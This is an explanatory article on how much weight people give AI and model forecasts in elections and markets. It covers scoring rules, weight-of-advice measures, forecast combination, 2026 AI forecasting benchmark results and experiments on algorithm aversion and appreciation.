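# Over-reliance on AI forecasts in politics and markets

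## When does someone rely too much on a forecast?

A forecast states in advance how likely an event is or how large some quantity will be. Voters, investors and officials have long taken forecasts from statistical models and from other people. They now also take them from large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from text. Over-reliance means giving a forecast more weight, compared with one's own information, than its accuracy warrants, and under-reliance means giving it less. Identifying either fault takes more than watching what people do. It requires knowing how accurate the forecast is and how far the person moved towards it, and having a standard for how far they should have moved.

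### The forecasts in question

A poll-based election model starts from opinion polls. It averages them, usually with more weight on recent and larger polls, often adds economic data, and then simulates the election thousands of times with random errors about as large as past polling errors. If a candidate wins 7,000 of 10,000 simulated elections, the published forecast is 70%. (That is a chance of winning. The same candidate's expected share of the vote might be only 52%.)

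Financial models vary much more, from a simple regression of share prices on company earnings to machine-learning systems that process thousands of data series. They usually predict a quantity, such as next quarter's inflation or the price of oil in December, though some produce a probability, such as the chance that a borrower will default.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. When a contract that pays one dollar trades at 63 cents, people read the price as a 63% probability. This reading is approximate because fees, thin trading and traders' appetite for risk can move the price away from what the traders believe.

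An AI forecaster is an LLM, usually with search tools and a set research procedure, that estimates the probability of future events. A typical one searches for news on the question, writes out considerations for and against, and then gives a probability. Some systems repeat this process several times and average the results. Their accuracy has changed quickly, so any accuracy figure needs a date.

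These sources overlap. Traders read election models, and an AI forecaster with a search tool may find both the model and the market price. Forecasts based on the same inputs tend to have the same errors.

### Scoring a forecast

A forecaster is well calibrated if the probabilities they give match how often the events happen. For example, events given a 70% chance should happen about 70% of the time. One election cannot show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, because a 70% favourite should lose three times in ten, and a model whose 70% favourites never lost would be badly calibrated.

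Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Where it rains on 20% of days, a forecaster who gives a 20% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) describes the usual goal as calibration together with resolution, which is how far the forecasts differ from the base rate.

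The Brier score is the squared error of a probability forecast, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it doesn't. Over many well-calibrated 70% forecasts, the average score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

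Researchers publish Brier scores on different scales. Some add up the squared errors for "happens" and "does not happen", which doubles the score and gives a range from 0 to 2. Others multiply the ordinary score by 100.

| Forecast for an event that then happens | 0-to-1 scale | 0-to-2 scale | Multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 25 |
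| 12% | 0.77 | 1.55 | 77 |
| 0% | 1 | 2 | 100 |

Halving a score on the 0-to-2 scale converts it to the 0-to-1 scale, as does dividing by 100 a score that the researchers multiplied by 100. (Scores with no stated scale are on the 0-to-1 scale.) Misreading the scale is easy and can reverse a conclusion. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) mention in *Algorithm appreciation*, a set of experiments on how people take advice, that superforecasters averaged 0.25 in the first week of one tournament. Superforecasters are people who have ranked among the most accurate in forecasting tournaments. The paper uses the 0-to-2 scale, so their score on the 0-to-1 scale is 0.125. A reader who took 0.25 to be on the 0-to-1 scale would think that the superforecasters had done no better than a coin flip.

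The 12% row is a real case from the same experiments. The question was whether a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016. The advice was 12%, and the event happened on 29 December. The score is very bad, but only a run of such scores would show that the advice was foolish, since events with a 12% chance do happen.

### Measuring how far people move

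Most of the evidence on how people use forecasts comes from judge-advisor experiments, in which a person makes an estimate, sees advice, and may then revise the estimate. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) uses this design with an AI system as the advisor. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw an estimate of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and guessed again. Some read that the estimate came from an algorithm and others that it came from earlier participants. Since everyone saw the same number, any difference in how much the two groups revised their guesses had to come from the label.

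Researchers express the movement as the weight of advice:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{revised estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose someone gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning, sees a model's forecast of 70%, and revises to 55%. The weight they gave the forecast is (55 − 40) / (70 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the forecast, and 1 means they adopted it fully.

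The measure is unstable when the first estimate is close to the advice. If two people see the 70% forecast and then lower their estimates by three points, the weight is −0.1 for the person who began at 40% and −1.5 for the person who began at 68%. If the first estimate equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. To deal with these problems, Logg and colleagues reset weights below 0 to 0 and weights above 1 to 1. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, also drops cases where the advice and first estimate are less than five units apart. These adjustments are sensible, but the average weight depends somewhat on which ones the researchers chose.

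The method also requires people to make a first estimate before they see the advice. Outside the laboratory, people often see the published forecast first and never form their own view. In those cases, the formula can't be used.

### What counts as too much

A weight of 0.5 is high or low only relative to some standard. The usual standard in research on AI advice applies to single answers. As Raees and Papangelis (2026) summarise it in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, people over-rely when they accept incorrect AI advice and under-rely when they reject correct advice. *Show me the evidence* (2026) also counts inappropriately handing over a decision to an AI system as over-reliance.

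This standard suits forecasting badly. A 70% forecast is not wrong just because the event does not happen. The standard also works badly for plain yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right and a person gets 70 right, and the person cannot tell which of the model's answers are wrong. The person does best by always following the model, yet each of the ten resulting errors would count as over-reliance.

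*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) points to the same contradiction in published experiments. People with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they follow the advice too little. Yet researchers who apply the usual definition, which counts accepting a wrong recommendation as over-reliance, trace most of the loss to over-reliance.

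Guo and colleagues measure reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation when it differs from their own. They compare this rate with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information and correctly judges, in each case, which recommendation is more likely to be right. A person over-relies on the AI if their rate is higher than the ideal one and under-relies if it is lower.

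They then separate following the AI too often from following it on the wrong occasions. In an invented example, always following the better of the two sources gives 80 right answers in 100, an ideal decision-maker gets 90, and a real participant gets 82. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the AI as often as this participant would get 88. Of the eight answers separating the participant from the ideal, two are lost to the wrong amount of reliance and six to following the AI on the wrong occasions, which telling the participant to trust the AI more or less would not fix.

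Researchers have not agreed on one standard for appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured it objectively and sorted them under three rival views, two with ten studies each and one with two. Two papers that both report over-reliance may therefore have measured different things.

Automation bias means following an automated system's output instead of checking other evidence. Raees and Papangelis list it among the causes of over-reliance, but it can occur without over-reliance because it concerns how someone reached a decision. For example, an editor who copies a model's 85% forecast without checking any polls shows automation bias. But if the model already includes everything the editor would have found in the polls, copying the forecast may still have been the most accurate choice.

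### The best weight

For numerical estimates there is an exact standard. Assume that the person's estimates and the advice are both unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero. Write h for the spread (standard deviation) of the human's errors, a for the spread of the advice's errors, and r for the error correlation, which is how far the two are wrong on the same questions in the same direction. If the person puts weight w on the advice and 1 − w on the first estimate, the variance of the combined error is

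$$w^2a^2 + (1-w)^2h^2 + 2w(1-w)\,r\,h\,a$$

Differentiating with respect to w and setting the result to zero gives the weight with the smallest error:

$$w^* = \frac{h^2 - r\,h\,a}{h^2 + a^2 - 2\,r\,h\,a}$$

*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022) traces the method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger. The proof is in the teaching notes *Combination of Forecasts*. Here, w is the same quantity as the weight of advice, so an experimenter who knows h, a and r can compare the weight people gave the advice with the weight they should have given it.

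Suppose an analyst's oil-price forecasts have an error spread of 20 dollars a barrel and a model's have a spread of 10. If their errors are unrelated (r = 0), the best weight on the model is 400 / 500 = 0.8. The analyst is half as accurate but still gets a fifth of the weight, because unrelated errors partly cancel. If the spreads stay the same but the errors are correlated at r = 0.5, the best weight on the model is (400 − 100) / (400 + 100 − 200) = 1.0, and the analyst's forecast adds nothing.

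| Weight on the model | Error spread, r = 0 | Error spread, r = 0.5 | Error spread, r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 11.2 | 13.2 | 14.3 |
| 0.8 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 11.5 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When the model is this much better than the person, relying on it too little adds more error than relying on it too much. Even at r = 0, where copying the model outright is over-reliance, copying is more accurate than averaging the two forecasts equally.

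At r = 0.8, the best weight on the model's figure is 1.33, which means the analyst should move past that figure, away from the first estimate. *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016), which treats the same algebra for physical measurements, says the less accurate source gets a negative weight once the correlation exceeds the ratio of the two spreads, here 10/20. This happens because both sources then tend to err in the same direction, with the analyst erring further, so the gap between them suggests which way the model is wrong. Using that information requires knowing r accurately, and hardly anyone does.

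When a person and their adviser are equally accurate, the best weight on the advice is 0.5 however correlated their errors are, unless the errors are identical. Logg and colleagues accordingly use 0.5 as the benchmark for advice from one randomly chosen participant. For an algorithm that averages 314 earlier participants, they use 1. This matches the formula almost exactly, because if the person is no better informed than the earlier participants, their estimate is one of 315 and the best weight on the average is 314/315.

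In everyday forecasting, people must estimate h, a and r from a limited record, and this often goes wrong. Plain averages frequently beat weights that should in theory be better, which Wang and colleagues call the forecast combination puzzle. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) attributes this to the uncertainty in weights estimated from a short error history, which adds to the error of the combined forecast. So a person who moves halfway towards a source of unknown quality is not obviously making a mistake, even if someone with full knowledge of the errors would have moved further.

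### Why probabilities are harder

When the forecasts are probabilities, the formula is only a guide, because it finds the best weighted average and the best answer may lie outside the range that any average can reach. Satopää and Ungar give the example of several forecasters who each arrive at 0.9 from different evidence. Every average of their forecasts is 0.9, but the combined evidence justifies a higher probability. If there are two forecasters with wholly separate evidence, and the odds start even, Bayes' rule multiplies 9 to 1 by 9 to 1 to give 81 to 1, or about 99%. Satopää and Ungar prove more generally that a weighted average of differing calibrated forecasts is under-confident, meaning it is too close to the base rate.

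Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain how this comes about. Near the ends of the scale, errors have room in only one direction: a forecast that should be 99% can slip a long way down and hardly at all up. Each forecaster also knows that some information is missing and shades the number towards 50%. That is prudent for each of them alone, but the shading stays in the average even though the group as a whole knows more than any member. Their remedy replaces the average p with

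$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

where k is greater than 1. With k = 2.5, an average of 60% becomes 73%. Satopää and Ungar warn against always pushing towards the nearer end of the scale. If it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast is 30%, the evidence points towards rain, and the correction should raise the number.

The weight of advice has the same problem. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely, and then sees a forecast of 90% from a model with different evidence, might reasonably go to 95%. That is a weight of 1.5, because they moved 15 points when the forecast was 10 points away. Trimming reduces the weight to 1, the same as for someone who copied the model.

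### Why agreement proves little

Two political analysts might each end up with an election model's number nine times in ten. The first reads the same public polls that go into the model. Her errors resemble the model's and are larger, so a weight near 1 on the model is about right and she loses nothing by copying it. The second has private polling from a few districts, which the model lacks. His errors are less like the model's, and each time he copies it he discards information that would have improved the forecast. Only the second analyst relies too much on the model, but a log of their final answers would not show the difference.

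Raees and Papangelis similarly criticize studies that only count how often people agree with an AI system, because the count doesn't show when people were right or whether the advice influenced them. Some of the agreement may have existed before the advice arrived, so Guo and colleagues exclude every case where the person's and the AI's recommendations already matched. To show over-reliance, we therefore need to know how good the model is and what else the person knows, neither of which the rate of agreement shows. Anyone with a long enough record of forecasts and outcomes can check the model. It is harder to find out what the person knows, and the best evidence is usually the estimate they wrote down before they saw the model's.

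## How accurate are AI forecasts of politics and markets?

As of late 2026, the best specialised AI forecasters are about as accurate as teams of professional human forecasters on questions that resolve within a few months. Someone with no special knowledge of an ordinary political or economic question should therefore move their own estimate most of the way towards such a forecast. The forecast is less useful to someone who has already checked the betting odds or polling averages, because these systems use those too and have not clearly improved on them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a November 2026 blog essay that draws on conversations with forecasting researchers, puts general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind the specialised systems.

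### How an AI forecaster works

A scaffold is the program that guides an LLM through its research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes the system built by one company, Cassi AI. The system breaks the question into sub-questions, writes search queries, fetches recent material and discards anything outdated or irrelevant. Several models then make forecasts from the remaining material, and another LLM analyses their reasoning and produces a final probability.

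The forecasting step can be quite simple. Metaculus, a forecasting website that runs tournaments for people and bots, publishes the prompt its own bots use. The model receives the question, the exact rules for deciding the answer, and a summary of the news. Before giving a probability, it has to write down how much time is left, what the outcome will be if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. The prompt also includes the reminder that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. Many systems also look up base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened, and adjust them for the case at hand.

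Much of AI's advantage over human forecasters comes from its ability to do long, tedious research. Telling the Future (2026), a newsletter whose author works with the forecasting company Preseen, reports that Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's PDFs to answer a single question.

Developers combine several runs or several models because any one answer is partly random. This works only if the runs or models are good. Metaculus scores bots against a team of human professionals, where 0 means they did equally well and a negative score means the humans did better. In spring 2026, the best single bot scored −4.51, and teams of two to ten top bots scored around −2. In the summer, the ten best bots together scored −0.26, but all 274 together scored −12.08 (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*).

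Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, follows an AI system from the company FutureSearch as it forecasts whether the rate of colds in the United States will halve by 2040. Within two minutes, the system had started three subagents (copies of the model with their own research tasks) and read 16 websites. After five minutes, at a cost of eight dollars, it put the probability at 7% and cited 212 sources. Preseen's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but nobody will know until 2040 whether the forecasts were well founded.

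### ForecastBench and the superforecasters

The claim that AI has caught up with the best human forecasters rests largely on ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's ongoing test of AI forecasts. Half of its questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and a program generates the other half, called "dataset questions", from sources such as economic statistics and share prices. Epoch AI points out that no model can have seen the outcomes in training, because they haven't happened yet when the forecasts are made.

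In July 2026 the institute announced that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, 41% of the time. The p-values for the xAI and Google DeepMind systems were between 0.14 and 0.16. Failing to find a difference does not show that there is none, and the institute says only that AI has "likely" reached parity. AI systems look stronger on dataset questions, where 17 entries rank above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard.

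Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied eight days later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are serious. The human scores all come from one exercise in July 2024, in which the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. They normally do better when they argue and revise. The AI systems also answered different, later questions, so the comparison needs a statistical adjustment for difficulty, which the institute concedes grows less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

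Good Judgment also objects that some of the market questions are easy to answer from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Its most important objection for anyone deciding how much to rely on these systems is that they may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and the forecasts of one older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

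In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous forum post with a detailed method, Dominus (2026) worked out how much the market price contributes to forecast scores. The scores below use the Brier Index, which converts a difficulty-adjusted Brier score B into 100 × (1 − √B). Higher is better, and always answering 50% scores 50.

| Forecaster on ForecastBench's market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
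| Always answers 50% | 50 |
| The benchmark's own plain models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the market price | 68.1 |
| Copies the market price it was shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (median forecast) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

The plain models did little better than a coin flip when the prompt left out the market price, and they did worse than if they had just repeated the price when it was included. Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. This standard is slightly harsh, because that price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt. Of these entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market price. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, though Cassi and the superforecasters each came close.

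This similarity limits what a reader gains by consulting an AI after checking the market. The errors of the two are highly correlated, so counting them as separate opinions would be a mistake. The similarity doesn't prove that the leading systems copy market prices, since a good independent forecast will also be close to a good price. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and at least one wrote that the market had it about right.

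### The Metaculus Cup and the professionals

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and Preseen's system came third. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported that forecasters on Metaculus gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. When the Cup ended on 5 September, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to the Hindustan Times. Jeffrey Liang, working alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours. It beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

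Telling the Future reasonably calls such tournaments exhibition results, because the people who enter are not necessarily the best human forecasters and they choose how much time to spend. A contest of about fifty questions also depends a lot on luck. Halfway through the summer Cup, only two of the top ten humans and two of the top ten AI systems from spring were repeating their success, by Astral Codex Ten's count. One of Preseen's bots had fallen to about fortieth.

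A separate Metaculus series comes closer to a controlled comparison. Ten professional forecasters and the bots answer the same questions, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so the bots can't copy them. It also picks a team of ten bots by their results on other questions, so it doesn't credit bots that merely got lucky on the shared ones.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Did the professionals win significantly? |
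|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

AI forecasting changed so much between mid-2025 and spring 2026 that most older verdicts on it are useless as a guide to current systems. Good Judgment's July post still cited the professionals' lead "by a large margin". The 95% confidence interval for the spring difference between bots and professionals ran from −4.87 to 2.37, over 99 questions, so a modest advantage for either side remains possible. The best individual forecasters are still human. In the summer, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, down from nine in the spring.

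I would put less weight on papers that claim victory over superforecasters by testing models on past events.

 

*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a Metaculus review, distrusts them because information about the outcome often leaks into the model's research.

### The midterms of November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of the US Congress on 3 November 2026, and nearly every forecaster had favoured them. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) graded the final forecasts. Morris runs FiftyPlusOne, one of the poll-based models in the comparison.

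| Forecaster | Chance of a Democratic House | Brier score | Chance of a Democratic Senate | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyPlusOne (poll-based model) | 98% | 0.0003 | 79% | 0.043 |
| Silver Bulletin (poll-based model) | 96% | 0.0016 | 82% | 0.032 |
| Polymarket (prediction market) | 94.5% | 0.003 | 76% | 0.056 |
| Kalshi (prediction market) | 94% | 0.004 | 75.5% | 0.060 |

Morris adds that his forecast for control of Congress beat Kalshi's in both chambers on all 95 days from August to Election Day. This is closer to one victory than 190, because his model gave the Democrats a better chance than Kalshi's prices did on every one of those days, and the Democrats won. A New York Times analysis quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026) found that the markets did no better than election models for most of the race but did better near the end, once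 the polls were out of date.

The markets also got some races badly wrong. On the afternoon of the vote, they gave the Republican who lost South Carolina's Senate race a 70% chance of winning, according to *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). Polymarket had the losing Republican in Iowa at 59%, according to Jaime's *How accurately did polling, Polymarket data predict 2026 election results?* (2026). Blaze Media's *As polls faltered, prediction markets knew a blue wave was coming* (2026) notes that the eventual loser in Kansas stood at 80% or more for most of the year, and that traders switched sides only on 30 October.

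Kalshi announced that its markets had called 98% of the decided races correctly, and Polymarket claimed 98.4%. In UA.News' *Kalshi claims 98% accuracy in US election forecasts*, Ross Dalke, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, objects that many of these races were fairly predictable even before voting day. These percentages also don't measure how confident the forecasts were. For example, Kalshi and Decision Desk HQ's model both count as correct on Ohio's Senate race. WVXU's *Prediction markets, polls took different paths to the right answers* (2026) found that Kalshi gave the Democrat a 70% chance two days before the election, while the model never gave him more than 57% from 10 September on.

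There is little evidence from the midterms on how accurately LLMs forecast elections. Two weeks before the vote, Wheeler (2026), in *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, told ten chatbots to read the polls, the betting markets and his own model. All ten predicted that Democrats would win both chambers. When he took those sources away, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate. The test was informal, with one answer from each chatbot, but it suggests that a chatbot's election forecast is mostly a summary of other people's forecasts.

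### How many elections would a test need?

Suppose a model gives each favourite an 80% chance of winning, but favourites win only 70% of the time. If the forecasts were sound, the share of favourites who win over n independent elections would have a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / n). The ten-point gap equals two standard errors when n is 64. The United States holds a national election every two years, so 64 elections would take 128 years, and the test would still miss the error about half the time.

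Counting individual races helps less than it seems to, because a polling error in one state usually appears in others. If n races have errors with a correlation of ρ between each pair, they carry as much information about a model's average error as

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent races. With ρ = 0.2, the 435 House seats are worth about five. The 2026 misses in South Carolina and Iowa fit this pattern, since both favoured the Republican. In such a year, whoever leans furthest towards the winning party tends to come out on top, and a model with a permanent lean in that direction would look excellent until the next election went the other way.

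Nobody can tell from the midterms whether poll-based models are better than markets, or whether 79% was a better forecast for the Senate than 76%. A long record can show that a forecaster is badly wrong. AI forecasters can build such a record quickly because they can answer hundreds of unrelated questions in a season, but a good average over all subjects doesn't establish that they are good at forecasting elections.

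### Prices and winning bets

Markets are a harder test than most political questions, because the price already reflects what other people know. An AI system that matches superforecasters on questions about share prices has not shown that it can beat the market, which is what an investor needs.

The Financial Times compared how well an AI forecaster, the market and superforecasters predicted the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. According to Good Judgment, the AI only matched the market, and it cited market prices as a main input in its explanations. Before the September 2025 cut, superforecasters kept the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI fell below 90%. Good Judgment presents this as a victory for its forecasters, but the sample is small because the Fed sets rates only about eight times a year.

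Some of the reported winnings are large. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on Kalshi in seven months, according to the Hindustan Times. FutureSearch's $100,000 Kalshi portfolio gained 6% between June and September. One founder told Astral Codex Ten that his company was beating the stock market by 25%.

These successes are self-selected, since people whose bots lost money don't tell journalists, and the Preseen developer's return was the sixth best in Kalshi's history. Growing 35 dollars to 1.94 million takes about 16 doublings. If a million people each staked everything on 16 successive coip flips, about 15 would win them all by luck. The developer probably had real skill, since his system could search far more markets than a person can, but the skill was in finding neglected markets with wrong prices. He told Astral Codex Ten that he couldn't repeat his success because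 his AI had already taken the easy profits. His return is weak evidence about whether an AI's forecast of a heavily traded price deserves more weight than the price itself.

### Where to expect failure

The evidence on accuracy is weak for rare events because the usual scores change very little when a forecaster misjudges their probability. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². A forecaster who says 0.2% when the true probability is 2% is wrong by a factor of ten, yet has an expected score of 0.0199, compared with 0.0196 for one who says 2%. That error would barely show on a leaderboard, even though it would matter a great deal to an insurer or a defence ministry.

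Badly posed questions cause problems that more research can't fix. In the forecast about colds, the superforecaster's range of 5 to 10% depended on an ambiguity in the wording. FutureSearch also noted that the United States doesn't routinely count colds, so a real halving might be impossible to verify. Its 7% forecast therefore combines the chance that colds halve with the chance that the halving can be verified.

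According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year before November 2026 on conditional questions, such as how the economy will do if a given party wins. The systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Even a correct answer can mislead, because a bad economy may be the reason the party wins. In that case, the forecast of a bad economy afterwards would not be evidence about the party's policies.

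Assuming that the status quo will continue helps forecasters on most questions, but it does the most damage when the underlying pattern suddenly changes. The best-documented example is AI progress. Top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it year after year, and in summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of unsolved problems in mathematics, within the year. Astral Codex Ten counts this among their failures, but also reports the defence that 5% events sometimes happen and that the misses on AI may be correlated, so that they count as one large miss.

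An AI that anchors on market prices will also overreact when the market does. Good Judgment recalls that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures traders swung towards betting that the Fed would stop raising rates, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. No AI forecaster took part, so any claim about how one would have behaved is a guess.

AI forecasts of events several years away are largely untested. The Metaculus Cup covers four months, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* noted in April 2026 that the questions resolved so far leaned towards the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, thinks that human judgement still has an edge over several years, but good AI forecasters have not existed for long enough to test this.

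## How much weight do people give a machine's forecast?

People usually move only part of the way towards a machine's forecast. In the experiments described here, the average weight of advice (0 for someone who ignores the forecast, 1 for someone who adopts it) mostly falls between about 0.15 and 0.65. That is too little when the machine is much more accurate than the person. But people are poor at telling a good machine from a bad one, so they sometimes give a bad forecast more weight than it deserves.

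The weight people give a machine's forecast depends a great deal on what they have seen of the algorithm and on whom they compare it with, so two well-known papers that appear to disagree can both be right. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg and colleagues found that people give advice more weight if they think an algorithm produced it.

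### Watching the machine fail

Dietvorst and his colleagues asked people to predict how well students would do, or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. An algorithm made the same predictions and was more accurate on average. Participants chose between its forecasts and a person's, usually their own. Before choosing, some saw how well the algorithm had done, and others saw no results.

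*Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it* (Tse, Hanaki and Mao, 2022) reports that people who had seen an algorithm's errors chose it less often, even when they had also seen it outperform humans. Participants were more forgiving of their own and other people's mistakes than of the algorithm's. This preference for human judgement over an algorithm's is called algorithm aversion, and in this study it made participants' forecasts worse.

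The experiments did not find a general dislike of algorithms, although the name "algorithm aversion" suggests one. Logg and colleagues point out that participants who had seen no results either preferred the algorithm or were indifferent. Later papers have nonetheless cited the experiments as evidence that people trust humans more than computers.

Even a perfectly calibrated model's favourites sometimes lose, so someone who drops a model after its first upset may go back to a source that is wrong more often.

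In all the 2015 experiments, the algorithm forecast more accurately than people, so avoiding it was a mistake. Tse and colleagues tested what happens when the algorithm isn't always better. Participants forecast share prices, saw an algorithm's forecast, and could then revise their own. Some had a good algorithm and others a poor one, and the researchers told them its overall accuracy. Some participants also practised first, which showed them how good they were at the task.

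People with little experience gave the good algorithm and the poor one about the same weight. People who had practised gave both less weight, whether they could infer that they were more or less accurate than the algorithm. On average, participants relied on the good algorithm about as much as they should have, but they would have done better to ignore the poor one. Their use of the poor algorithm was over-reliance in the strict sense, because the researchers knew how accurate both the people and the algorithm were.

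People who always move halfway toward a model's forecast can give it too little weight or too much. The oil analyst in the earlier example had an error spread of 20 dollars against the model's 10, so moving halfway would give the model too little weight. If the model's spread were 40 dollars and its errors were unrelated to the analyst's, the best weight for the model would be only 0.2. Moving halfway would then give a combined spread of 22.4 dollars, which is worse than the analyst's 20 dollars without the model.

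### The same number under two labels

Logg and colleagues changed only the stated source of the advice and gave people no information about its past accuracy. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph. Those who thought the advice came from an algorithm gave it an average weight of 0.45, compared with 0.30 among those who thought it came from earlier participants. People also relied more on advice they thought was algorithmic in other tasks, including predicting romantic attraction.

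| What people estimated | Participants | Weight on "algorithm" advice | Weight on human advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| The position of songs in the next US chart | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How attractive one stranger would find another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| The man's weight, with a single participant as the human adviser | 102 | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers, many from the mailing list of a society for the study of judgement, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, they predicted that people would give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but people actually gave the algorithm's advice 0.11 more weight.

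Some of this preference is reasonable. In the last row of the table, the human adviser was one unknown participant, and most people would expect an algorithm to do better. The other rows are harder to explain this way, because the human advice was the average of 48 to 415 people's estimates. Perhaps participants didn't realise how accurate such averages are.

The preference can also reverse when the human adviser is an expert. *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters* (Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues, 2020) cites a 2009 experiment by Önkal and colleagues in which people forecasting share prices gave the same advice less weight when it was attributed to a statistical model than when it was attributed to a human expert.

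In August 2024, researchers showed 1,800 American investors a forecast that the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, would return 5% over the next year. The wording came from a Goldman Sachs report, and only the stated source varied: the bank's analysts, its analysts using advanced AI, or an AI model alone. Investors generally closed about half the gap between their earlier expectation and the forecast, so someone who began at the sample's average of 8.3% would end up near 6.6%. Investors moved significantly less when the analysts were said to have used AI.

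The investors also found both AI versions less credible than the analysts' own forecast. The researchers attribute the smaller movement to this low credibility, but the explanation doesn't fit perfectly, because investors found the AI-only forecast the least credible, yet the clear drop in movement came when analysts and AI worked together. The AI-only version also left out Goldman Sachs' name, so investors may have been reacting to that. The version with analysts and AI kept the name, which makes it a cleaner test.

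In a second experiment, 600 investors saw the forecast attributed to ChatGPT, and they trusted it no more than the unnamed model, and possibly less. Another 600 read the forecast before learning who had made it, and its credibility fell when the source turned out to be AI.

Some evidence also suggested that investors react to how technical a method sounds. They moved further towards a forecast from "ordinary least squares", the standard way of fitting a line to data, than towards one from deep learning or a "Best Linear Unbiased Estimator". Under textbook assumptions, ordinary least squares is the best linear unbiased estimator, so these investors were partly responding to the method's name.

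These results suggest that people give a forecast more weight when it is labelled as an algorithm's than when it is attributed to strangers, but less than when it is attributed to respected professionals. This explanation is plausible, but the experiments also differ in date, subject and wording ("algorithm" or "AI"), any of which might account for part of the difference.

### Choosing between an algorithm and oneself

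Logg and colleagues reused the airline-passenger task from the 2015 experiments. Before making any estimate, 403 people chose whose answer would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's answer, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own answer. Participants were most confident in the algorithm, then in themselves, then in another participant.

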